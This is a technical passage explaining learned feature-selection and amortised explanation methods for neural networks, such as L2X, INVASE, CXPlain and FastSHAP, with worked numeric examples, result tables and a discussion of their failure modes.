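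The remedies therefore change how the network is built and trained. Replacing the crude final stage with one that preserves the image's spatial layout made the scores highlight the relevant shapes. Another technique multiplies the input by its scores, runs the network again and penalises any difference between the old and new scores. In the example, keeping only x₁, which has all the weight in (6, 0), would change the prediction from 6 to 0, while keeping only x₂ would leave it at 6. On the synthetic images, this training made predictions from the filtered input much more stable. Averaging ten networks also helped, and the average keeps the same additive form.

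The largest improvement came from giving the network maps of the relevant pixels for some training examples. With 25 maps, covering about 3% of the examples, the scores became almost perfect. Such maps can only be made when someone knows which pixels should matter, and errors in them would carry over to the scores.

A more detailed prediction target can supply some of the same information. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a network on satellite images to predict how many pixels were flooded, without showing it where the water was. Each pixel's score was its estimated probability of being under water, and the prediction was the sum of these scores. They measured the overlap between the predicted and hand-drawn flood areas on a scale from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.256, while one with the same architecture trained on the hand-drawn maps scored 0.332. A count doesn't determine which pixels are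 wet, but it rules out many score maps that would fit a yes-or-no label.

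## Training a selector to pick features for each input

Later layers can undo a small weight on a feature, but a predictor can't use the value of a feature that the selector has hidden.

Nobody tells the selector which features are right. It learns from how well the predictor does. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a general objective for training the two networks together. In slightly different notation, training maximises

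E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{m∼q(m|x)} [ log p(y | x ⊙ m) − λ|m| ]

Here q(m|x) is the probability that the selector picks mask m for input x, p(y | x ⊙ m) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y from the features shown, and |m| is the number of features shown. E is the average over the training examples and the masks that the selector might pick.

The penalty λ is subtracted from a mask's score once for each feature the mask shows. Suppose one mask shows three features and leads to a probability of 0.9 for the correct label, while another shows one feature and leads to 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the three-feature mask scores ln 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.405 and the one-feature mask scores ln 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.323, so the selector should prefer the one-feature mask. With λ = 0.05, the scores are −0.255 and −0.273, so it should prefer the three-feature mask.

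The selector is hard to train because a mask contains only zeros and ones. A tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves a sampled mask unchanged, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal from it. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Rationales for beer reviews

The design comes from work on text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted to justify a network's prediction with words from its input. They called these words a rationale, which had to be short and enough for the prediction on its own. Their selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. The predictor then receives only words sampled with those probabilities.

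Their labels were ratings, so they used squared error in place of the log-probability and minimised

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The last term counts how often the mask switches between hiding and showing, so scattered words are penalised more than phrases. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, and three isolated words cause six. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their main test, so the total penalty is 7λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the isolated words.

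That test used 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. The table gives the percentage of selected words that fell in the sentences marked for the relevant aspect. All methods selected about the same share of the text, 13% or 14% for appearance and 7% for the other two.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
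|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each word chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These are good results for a network that never saw an annotated rationale in training. But the measure is lenient, because it counts any selected word in the right sentence as correct and ignores relevant words that the selector left out. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer also had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a remark about the smell helps to predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore made the task easier by training on subsets of reviews where the correlation was weaker. The objective rewards any words that predict the label, so the selector learns to pick the words about appearance only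 if other words predict the appearance rating less well.

They also tested the method on finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Searching with the full text of a question gave a mean average precision of 53.0. Using a selector that kept 11.6% of the words raised this to 54.6, and searching with the title alone gave 60.0. The selector therefore removed some of the noise but did not summarise a question as well as its title did.

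### L2X and the fixed budget

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used a selector to explain models that already exist. Their method, L2X, takes its labels from the existing model's predicted probabilities, so it needs inputs but no correct answers. The user chooses a number k, and the selector looks for the k features with the highest mutual information with the model's output:

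I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(Y | X_S) − log P(Y) ]

The mutual information between the features shown, X_S, and the output, Y, measures how much knowing X_S reduces uncertainty about Y. If Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information is 0 when the features shown are irrelevant and ln 2, about 0.69, when they determine Y. The choice of features doesn't affect P(Y), so maximising the average of log P(Y | X_S) also maximises the mutual information.

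Nobody knows P(Y | X_S), though, and there is a separate one for every subset. For ten words out of 400, that is more than 10¹⁹ subsets. L2X replaces them all with one predictor network Q, which receives zeros in place of the hidden features. For any predictor,

E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ] ≤ E[ log P(Y | X_S) ]

with equality only if its probabilities are exactly right. For example, if the features shown make Y = 1 with probability 0.8 and the predictor says 0.6, the left side is −0.59 and the right side is −0.50. Training both networks to raise the left side therefore improves the predictor, the selection or both, and it can never overstate how informative a fixed subset is. It can understate it, however, and by different amounts for different subsets, which causes trouble later on. As Covert and colleagues point out, the interpretation in terms of mutual information holds only if the predictor's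 probabilities are correct.

L2X gets a gradient by softening the choice of features. Suppose the selector gives three features probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to pick a feature with those probabilities is to take their logarithms, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each, and choose the largest sum. With random numbers of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the sums are −0.59, −0.30 and −1.91, so the second feature wins. L2X doesn't take the largest. It divides the sums by a temperature τ and applies the softmax:

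Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

This is a draw from the Concrete distribution. At τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the result is (0.05, 0.95, 0.00), which is close to selecting only the second feature. At τ = 1 it would be (0.38, 0.51, 0.10). The result changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass from the predictor back to the selector. However, the predictor trains on masks whose entries aren't exactly 0 or 1. Here 5% of the first feature's value gets through, and a network can amplify it.

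To choose k features, L2X makes k independent draws and keeps the largest value for each feature. Two draws can land on the same feature, which happens 38% of the time with the probabilities above, so k is an upper limit on the number of features selected during training. If the selector spreads its probability evenly over ten words, ten draws select only about 6.5 different words on average. When L2X explains an input, it skips the random draws and selects the k features with the largest weights, so users see masks with more features than the predictor usually trained on.

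Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. When the network received only the ten words L2X selected, with zeros in place of the rest, its prediction stayed the same for more than 90% of reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly above the 83.3% that an earlier study had reported for full reviews. In a test on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, a classifier given only four of the 49 patches in each image kept 95.8% of its original predictions.

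Ten words can evidently contain most of the information the network needs, but it is less clear that the network used those ten. The selector reads the whole review before choosing, so its choice of words may itself convey some of the information (the encoding problem).

### INVASE and one decision per feature

L2X selects the same number of features for every input, while *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature its own probability pᵢ and makes a separate on/off choice for each, so a mask can have any number of ones. An L0 penalty, λ|m|, keeps that number small, where |m| counts the features shown regardless of their values.

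Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, describes the goal as making the label's distribution given the features shown as close as possible to its distribution given all features. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average is

E[ log P(Y | X) ] − E[ log P(Y | X_S) ]

The first term doesn't depend on the selection, so minimising the whole expression means maximising the average of log P(Y | X_S), as in L2X, although Yoon lists the objective as a difference between the two methods. Jethani and colleagues also treat them as versions of one optimisation problem. The methods differ in how they handle the budget and the gradient. INVASE also gives the predictor the mask as an extra input, so that it can tell a hidden feature from a true zero.

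INVASE leaves the masks as zeros and ones. In each training step, it draws a mask, computes a reward R from the predictor's performance, and makes that mask more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. This works because of an identity that Lei and colleagues had used too:

∇ E[ R(m) ] = E[ R(m) · ∇ log q(m|x) ]

The right side is an average over masks, so we can estimate it by sampling masks, without differentiating anything with respect to a mask. Statisticians call it the score-function gradient, and machine learning researchers call the training method based on it REINFORCE.

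The reward in INVASE involves a third network, the baseline, which predicts the label from all the features:

R = log p_predictor(y) − log p_baseline(y) − λ|m|

Consider an input with three features and selection probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The selector draws the mask (1, 0, 1). From the first and third features, the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.7. The baseline gives it 0.6, and the penalty is 0.1 per feature. The reward is

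R = ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.154 − 0.2 ≈ −0.046

The predictor's improvement over the baseline was smaller than the penalty for selecting two features. The update changes each feature's logit, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). When features are selected independently, the derivative of log q with respect to that logit is mᵢ − pᵢ, so with a learning rate of 1 the logit changes by R(mᵢ − pᵢ).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
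|---|---|---|---|
| Selection probability pᵢ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mask mᵢ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mᵢ − pᵢ | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Change in logit | −0.009 | +0.014 | −0.023 |

The step lowers the logits of the two features shown and raises the logit of the hidden one. The selection probabilities are then about 0.799, 0.303 and 0.494.

This step raised the second feature's logit only because a mask without it did badly, and it never tested the feature itself. A single mask can't show which feature caused a low reward, so the method relies on comparing many. Suppose the next draw is (1, 0, 0), which is just as likely, and the predictor gives the correct label 0.69. The reward is now ln 0.69 − ln 0.6 − 0.1 ≈ +0.040, and the logits change by +0.008, −0.012 and −0.020. Over the two draws, the changes for the first two features nearly cancel, while the third feature's logit falls by 0.043. It should fall,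 because showing the third feature raised the probability by only 0.01.

The baseline makes these comparisons less noisy. Without it, the reward in the first draw would have been −0.557, twelve times as large in magnitude. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every reward would be negative or zero, and good masks would differ from bad ones only in how much training lowered their probability. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline's prediction doesn't depend on the mask and mᵢ − pᵢ averages to zero.

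The pseudo-code in Yoon's thesis needs a correction. As printed, its updates for the predictor and the baseline lower the log-probability of the correct label instead of raising it.

Choosing features independently has a drawback. If two features carry the same information and each has a selection probability of 0.5, the selector shows exactly one of them only half the time, and otherwise shows both or neither. To remove this drawback, Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, draw the random numbers behind the choices from a joint distribution with learned correlations, so that one choice can depend on another. An independent selector can also solve this problem by moving the two probabilities to 1 and 0, so the drawback may matter more during training than at the end. In the beer reviews, letting each choice depend on earlier ones raised precision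 by only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Choosing between a budget and a penalty

A fixed budget is easier to explain to users because someone who asks for ten words gets ten words. It also makes every explanation the same length and prevents the selector from satisfying its objective by selecting no features. Chen, Song and colleagues think the user should choose k. That makes sense when the limit comes from outside, such as when a screen has room for five measurements.

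Selecting the same number of features, k, for every input causes errors when inputs differ in how many features matter. In one synthetic dataset from Yoon's thesis, the sign of an eleventh feature determines which others matter. Counting that feature, three are relevant for some inputs and five for others. Selecting four every time adds an irrelevant feature to some explanations and omits a relevant one from the rest. Chen, Song and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant features in their synthetic tests, but nobody knows that number for real data.

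With a penalty of λ per feature, the selector can use three features for one input and five for another. Choosing λ is harder than choosing k, but λ has a concrete meaning. At λ = 0.1, a feature is worth showing only if it multiplies the probability of the correct label by more than e^0.1, or about 1.105. The penalty also limits how many features a useful mask can have. For two equally common classes, guessing gives an average log-probability of −0.69 and perfect prediction gives 0. Seven features add a penalty of 0.7, which is more than any mask could gain over guessing.

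A penalty is suitable when the goal is to learn how much evidence each case needs, and a budget when the display has a fixed size. A designer who uses a penalty should check how many features the selector picks and how much that number varies, because the same λ can select many features on one dataset and none on another.

### How training fails

A selector and a predictor have to learn from each other, though both start untrained. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, names this as a drawback of the basic design. Each training example has a single label for the whole text, and both networks have to learn from it.

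Score-function gradients make the problem worse, because the reward is one number for the whole mask. A few draws are enough to separate three features, but with hundreds of words, most of the variation in the reward comes from words other than the one whose logit is changing. In the beer reviews, both of Lei and colleagues' selectors chose poor rationales for smell early in training and became precise only after a few rounds of exploration. Lei and colleagues suggested further constraints on the selector and techniques for reducing variance. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reused their model with the Gumbel trick described above, to make training faster and more stable. Softened masks are the safer default for long inputs, provided that someone checks the trained selector using masks of only zeros and ones.

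Even with a smoother gradient, the selector can settle on a worse feature. Suppose a predictor shown only feature A can learn to be right 70% of the time, and one shown only feature B can learn to be right 90% of the time. By chance, the selector starts out showing A almost every time. The predictor learns to use A, which gives an average log-probability of −0.61. It has rarely seen B, so it assigns 50% to each answer when B appears, which gives −0.69. The selector therefore learns to show A even more often. The predictor could reach −0.33 with enough training on B, but it won't get that training. Each network has adapted correctly to the other, but they are stuck with the worse feature. Researchers call this interlocking, and Jaakkola returned to it in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), which he co-authored.

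Interlocking can also make the masks collapse. Once B's selection probability has fallen to 0.01, the predictor receives B in only one example out of a hundred. If the selector favors the same features early in training for every kind of input, it ends up selecting them for every input. It then produces a global ranking but takes as much work to train as a selector that produces local ones. With a penalty, the masks can become empty. Early in training, the predictor gains little from any feature, so even a reasonable λ can make the selector drop all the features before the predictor has learned to use them. Starting with λ at zero and raising it slowly reduces this risk.

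Several remedies give the predictor information that the selector can't remove. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reviews some of them. A2R uses soft attention to pass information from the full text to the predictor, so the predictor doesn't have to rely only on a poor early selection. 3PLAYER adds another predictor that works from the words left out, which can show that the selector has missed useful evidence. In FR, the selector and the predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations, so what one learns about a word is available to the other.

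Another remedy is to train the predictor on random masks, as Wojtas and Chen do at the start of their search for a global ranking. In the example, a predictor trained this way would have learned to use both A and B, so the selector would have preferred B. Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks throughout.

### Rationale extraction since 2025

Lei and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, while current systems usually start from a much stronger language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* cites experiments in which the existing frameworks produced poor rationales with such models, and it proposes a framework designed for them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) proposes a form of self-training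 that is differentiable from end to end, which would avoid the noisy score-function gradients.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes an experiment that removed prediction accuracy from the selector's objective, so that the selector chose what amounted to random noise. The predictor still learned to classify these selections with very high accuracy. In an example described as cherry-picked, the selector includes a full stop in its rationale for a positive review and leaves it out for a negative one. The full stop has no sentiment, but the predictor can infer the label from whether it was selected. High accuracy on the selected words is therefore weak evidence that the words matter, even though the joint objective rewards it and many papers report it as a success.

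*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) questions the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which is the objective behind L2X and most later rationale extractors. One weakness of MMI is that a word adds less log-probability when other words have already brought the label's probability close to 1. Suppose the word "delicious" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.9, and "refreshing" then raises it to 0.95. The first word adds 0.59 to the log-probability and the second adds 0.05, so at λ = 0.1 the selector drops "refreshing". If the words' roles were reversed, it might drop "delicious" instead. A model that reads the whole review may well use both. Like the smallest sufficient subset for the max function, the selection can omit a feature that the model used. *Breaking Free from MMI* proposes to identify rationales by probing how much the network uses its input, instead of by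 how well the selected words predict the label.

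## Training a network to imitate measured importance

A selector learns indirectly, from how well a predictor does with the features the selector shows it. A more direct approach is to measure how removing features changes a model's predictions, then train a network to output the result as numbers or, if the network is a language model, in words. The measuring is slow, but it happens only during training. Researchers call this amortisation, because the work is spread over many later explanations.

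A network trained to imitate measured importance can output wrong scores because it reproduces the measurements badly (imitation error) or because the measurements themselves are wrong (target error).

### Attention with a target

Ordinary training gives attention weights no reason to match the effect of removing a feature. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, added a loss that gives them one. Their model has a small network, called an expert, for each feature or group of features. Expert i sees only xᵢ and outputs a contribution cᵢ. Gating networks read the internal states of all the experts and give each expert an attention weight aᵢ between 0 and 1. The prediction is

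y = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ

and the weights serve as the importance scores.

Splitting the features among experts prevents leaks in the contributions but not in the weights, because every gate takes input from every expert. This undermines Schwab and colleagues' argument that the split makes the weights safe to interpret as importance. Suppose expert 1 always contributes 1 and expert 2 always contributes 0. The prediction then equals a₁, which can depend entirely on x₂. Feature 1 would get high scores for the effect of feature 2.

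The added loss discourages such solutions. During training, one auxiliary predictor estimates the label from the internal states of all the experts, and others do so with one expert's state left out. The rise in error when expert i is missing, divided by the total rise over all experts, is the target for aᵢ. Training then minimises

(1 − α) · prediction error + α · KL(targets, weights)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α sets how much the match counts. The name comes from the economist Clive Granger, who called one variable a cause of another if it improves predictions beyond what all other information allows. With p experts, the method needs p + 1 auxiliary predictors, while Shapley values would need one for every subset.

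Schwab and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in 100 images of handwritten 8s and measured how far a classifier's prediction moved towards 3. Their weights did about as well as SHAP and took 3 seconds of processor time, compared with 982 for SHAP. They also measured how much the added loss reduces accuracy on two real problems, forecasting demand for prescription items at medical practices in England from 585 features in six groups and distinguishing five types of cancer by the activity of 100 genes.

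| Error on test data | Prescription demand | Cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedforward network | 32.87% | 1.10% |
| Experts without the added loss | 33.08% | 4.86% |
| Experts with the added loss | 33.85% (α = 0.04) | 2.16% (α = 0.05) |

In the forecasts, the added loss lowered accuracy by 0.77 percentage points but raised the squared correlation between weights and targets from 0.19 to 0.84. Schwab and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.1 and found that about 0.03 gave roughly 80% of the improvement in the match between weights and targets while keeping most of the accuracy. They suspect the gradients of the two losses interfere with each other.

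On the cancer data, the added loss more than halved the error of the mixture of experts. Without it, attention had collapsed onto a single gene for each type of cancer. On the test set of 161 people, the ordinary network made about two mistakes, and the mixture of experts made about eight without the added loss and three or four with it. The mixture of experts was less accurate than the ordinary network on both problems, with or without the added loss.

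Schwab and colleagues also searched the medical literature for the ten genes with the highest average weights. They found published support for all ten when the network was trained with the added loss, and for two when it was trained without it. They found support for eight of SHAP's top ten. This is evidence that the highly weighted genes are related to the disease, but not that the prediction depended on them. Even a perfect match between the weights and their targets wouldn't show that dependence, because the targets come from the auxiliary predictors and not from y.

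### CXPlain and the normalised target

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses a separate network, the explainer, to produce the scores, so the model being explained can be of any kind and needs no retraining. For each training example, the method runs the model once with all features and once with each feature masked, usually by replacing it with zero or its average over the dataset, and compares the losses.

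Suppose an input has three features and the model's loss is 0.2 when it sees all of them.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the feature removed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Increase over 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Target (increase divided by 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The explainer takes the three features as input and outputs three scores that add up to 1. If the target scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 and it outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its training loss is the KL divergence between them, 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.3) ≈ 0.12. Computing the targets for N examples with p features takes N(p + 1) runs of the model, so a table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns needs 210,000 runs. For images, Schwab and Karlen suggest removing blocks of pixels, because removing a single pixel rarely changes the model's output.

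Dividing by the total discards the scale. Increases of 0.003, 0.001 and 0 would produce the same targets, even though none of the features made much difference. The formula also needs extra rules for two cases. If removing the third feature lowered the loss to 0.1, the increases would be 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 and the targets 1, 1/3 and −1/3, but the divergence is undefined for negative targets. If every useful feature has an exact duplicate, all the increases can be 0, and the formula divides zero by zero.

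The targets depend on the correct label, which the explainer does not receive as input. For an input that could belong to either of two classes, its best output is the average of the two targets, weighted by how likely each class is. Schwab and Karlen point out that one can use the measured targets instead of the explainer when the labels are available, as they are during development.

The CXPlain paper tested the scores by masking the highest-scoring pixels in 100 images and measuring how much the model's output changed. With a U-net (a type of network designed to label every pixel of an image) as the explainer, CXPlain matched the best competing method on digits and beat the best one on photographs of gorillas and zebras. A plain network did significantly worse on the digits, which shows that the choice of explainer affects imitation error. The test repeats much of the procedure that produced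 the training targets, so it favours CXPlain and would not expose a fault in the masking.

CXPlain also estimates how uncertain each score is. Schwab and Karlen train several explainers, each on examples drawn at random, with repeats, from the training set. The median of their outputs is the score, and the width of the middle 90% of outputs is the uncertainty. On 100 unseen digit images, pixels with wider ranges tended to have larger ranking errors. Five explainers were enough to show this relationship, and it grew stronger with up to 100. However, every explainer is trained on the same kind of target, and the ranking errors also came from masking pixels. If masking mismeasures a pixel's importance, the explainers can all reproduce the error, and the range will be narrow even though the score is wrong.

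### FastSHAP

CXPlain removes one feature at a time, so it would assign no importance to either of two equal inputs to a max function. Shapley values don't have this problem, but computing them for a whole training set would be very slow. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer to output Shapley values without computing any of them first.

The method relies on an older mathematical result, which Kernel SHAP also uses. Shapley values are the scores φ that minimise

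Σ_S w(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ ]²

on the condition that all the scores together add up to v(all features) − v(∅). The outer sum runs over every subset except the empty and the full one. For d features, the weight is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. In other words, Shapley values are the best attempt to predict the model's output for every subset by adding up one number per feature.

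For the max function with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the subsets are {1} and {2}, both with value 1 and equal weight. The expression is then proportional to (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)². The scores have to add up to 1, so the minimum is at φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/2, which are the Shapley values. Without this constraint, the minimum would be at φ₁ = φ₂ = 1.

FastSHAP turns this expression into a training loss by drawing random inputs, classes and subsets. Suppose the explainer outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for the max function. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so a correction step subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.7 and 0.3. If the random subset is {1}, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the update raises φ₁ and lowers φ₂. If it is {2}, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the update raises φ₂ and lowers φ₁, more than twice as strongly. On average the scores move towards each other, and the two updates cancel out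 when both scores are 1/2. Neither subset alone is enough to determine the right scores, and no step uses a Shapley value as a label.

Updates based on a single subset are noisy, so for tabular data Jethani and colleagues draw 32 to 64 subsets per input and pair each one with its complement, the subset of all the other features. In the example, {1} and {2} are complements, so one pair gives the exact average.

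With enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the lowest possible loss gives exact Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues tested how close FastSHAP gets by comparing it with Kernel SHAP run until its estimates stopped changing. On three tables with 12, 60 and 96 columns, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to be as accurate as one pass of FastSHAP, and the best sampling method needed between 200 and 500.

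Whether training an explainer is worthwhile depends on how many explanations people need. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, enough time for Kernel SHAP to explain about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, which has fewer but larger photographs, training took 146 minutes, enough time for Kernel SHAP to explain about 134 images. Once trained, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in under three seconds.

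### Learning from noisy labels

FastSHAP avoids labels because accurate ones take a lot of computation. Covert, Kim and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) that very inaccurate labels can also work. For the max function, one quick estimate is to pick one random order of the features and credit whichever comes first. This gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Every label is wrong, but an explainer trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting their average, (1/2, 1/2).

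An explainer can be trained on noisy importance estimates if they are unbiased, because the errors cancel on average. Covert and colleagues prove that noise in unbiased labels leaves the solution unchanged and, for linear explainers, that it slows training. An explainer trained on biased labels learns the wrong function however much data there is. They confirmed these predictions on Imagenette, with images cut into 196 patches. Explainers trained on noisy Kernel SHAP estimates were much more accurate than their labels. Their error was similar to that of Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, about ten times as many as the labels used. Labels from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, gave poor results. For the same amount of computing, training on noisy labels was about as accurate as FastSHAP, and it is simpler to implement because it is ordinary regression.

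*Stochastic Amortization* leaves open whether many noisy labels are better than fewer accurate ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) prioritizes accuracy in its explainer for text classifiers, which learns from Shapley estimates precomputed with the most stable of the estimators compared. The explainer uses BERT, a language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers, and one linear layer turns that list into a score.

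Other successors extend the approach to new kinds of model. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the least-squares loss to agents that learn by trial and error. The scores can explain an agent's choice of action, the reward it can expect or its prediction of that reward. The guarantee of exact values covers only situations the agent encounters, so an explainer may fail in the unusual situations that people most want explained. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) covers neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a surface. Its explainer learns from Shapley values computed on coarse and fine grids, so it isn't limited to one resolution.

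### Predicting through Shapley values

Some networks compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction and use them as the importance scores. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) used Shapley values as the representations passed between layers. The values are exact in their shallow networks, but their deep networks guarantee only that irrelevant features score zero and that the scores add up correctly.

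*HarsanyiNet* (2023) computes exact Shapley values using a deep network built from Harsanyi interactions. An interaction is what a set of features adds to the output beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. For the maximum of two features that both equal 1, each feature alone has an interaction of 1, and the pair has an interaction of −1 because the output is 1 rather than 2. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives each feature its Shapley value, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. This design has no imitation error, but it limits the choice of network.

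*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) puts no such restriction on the architecture. Its network, ViaSHAP, outputs a score for each feature and adds the scores to make the prediction. Training combines the prediction error with FastSHAP's least-squares loss, and the values v(S) come from running the network itself on masked inputs. The best version was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. On 25 tabular datasets, it had the highest average rank, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of two strong methods based on decision trees. It did significantly better than the same network trained without the least-squares loss, and significantly better than versions built from standard layers.

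Alkhatib and colleagues also compared the scores with converged Kernel SHAP values for the same network, using cosine similarity (1 means identical proportions). With default settings, the best version's similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 across datasets. When they removed the final function that turns sums into probabilities, similarity rose above 0.87 on 23 of the 25 datasets. Similarity also depended heavily on how they hid features. On census data, it was 0.98 when they replaced hidden features with average values, and 0.45 when they replaced them with values from other rows and averaged the network's outputs.

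The proof that the trained scores are exact Shapley values assumes that the least-squares loss reaches zero. This is impossible for the max function, because both scores would have to be 1 and also add up to 1. Even when the loss cannot reach zero, the loss for whatever function the network computes is lowest at that function's Shapley values, provided the output is 0 when every feature is hidden.

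But training can also lower the loss by changing the function. The prediction error is measured only on complete inputs. If two columns are always equal, no training example determines the output for (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the network can output 1/2 for both. Scores of 1/2 and 1/2 then fit perfectly, because training has adjusted the measurements to agree with the scores. These scores describe the network correctly but don't show how well one column would predict the label without the other.

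### When the target is wrong

A larger explainer or more training can reduce imitation error, but neither corrects a wrong target. Suppose a model computes 6x₁ − 5x₂ and its training data contained only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). On these rows, it has learned to output the value that both columns share. Suppose also that the explainer is trained to match Shapley values computed by replacing hidden features with 0. Scoring the row (1, 1) then requires the model's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were not in its training data. Those outputs are 6 and −5, so the Shapley values are also 6 and −5, and an explainer with no imitation error would report them.

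These scores describe the formula correctly, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what the model relies on in real cases. Like marginal Shapley values, they depend on how the model responds to inputs it never saw in training. For example, a classifier trained on complete photographs may react to a grey patch as if it were an object.

One can detect imitation error by measuring the scores directly on some inputs that the explainer didn't train on and comparing them with the explainer's scores. A wide spread among the scores from CXPlain's explainers is another sign of it. Neither check detects a wrong target. In the example, the explainers would agree on 6 and −5, and Kernel SHAP would give the same scores however long it ran.

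Finding an error in the target requires changing the target. By default, FastSHAP replaces the original model with a surrogate, a second network trained on randomly masked inputs to match the original model's outputs. If the two rows are equally common, a good surrogate changes the scores to 1/4 and 1/4, the conditional Shapley values of the two identical columns. Scores that change this much with the rule for hidden features depend on that rule at least as much as on the model.

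Jethani and colleagues made this comparison on photographs, running Kernel SHAP once with hidden pixels set to zero and once with the surrogate. The table shows average accuracy as pixels are removed in order of score, highest first (lower is better), and as they are revealed in the same order (higher is better).

| | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-10, revealed | Imagenette, removed | Imagenette, revealed |
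|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP with surrogate | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Changing the target improved Kernel SHAP on all four measures, although the estimation method stayed the same. Part of the gain may come from the test, because its judge model was trained on masked images, much like the surrogate. FastSHAP and the second version of Kernel SHAP have the same target but different results, so at least one of them is far from that target. The table can't show which, because exact Shapley values for images take too much computation to obtain.

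Like any conditional method, a surrogate can assign importance to a column that the model never uses. Because the surrogate is itself a trained network, its mistakes on masked inputs also become part of the explainer's target. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP learned equally well from the surrogate, from averages over other rows and from fixed baseline values. The explainer will imitate whichever target it is trained on, so low imitation error is no reason to prefer one target over another.

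In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues later identified another weakness in FastSHAP's target. It scores features separately for each class, and the top features for one class leave out the evidence against it. A reader who sees only those features will find the class more likely than the full input justifies. Their alternative, FastSHAP-KL, produces one set of scores per input and favours features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values when every feature is visible.

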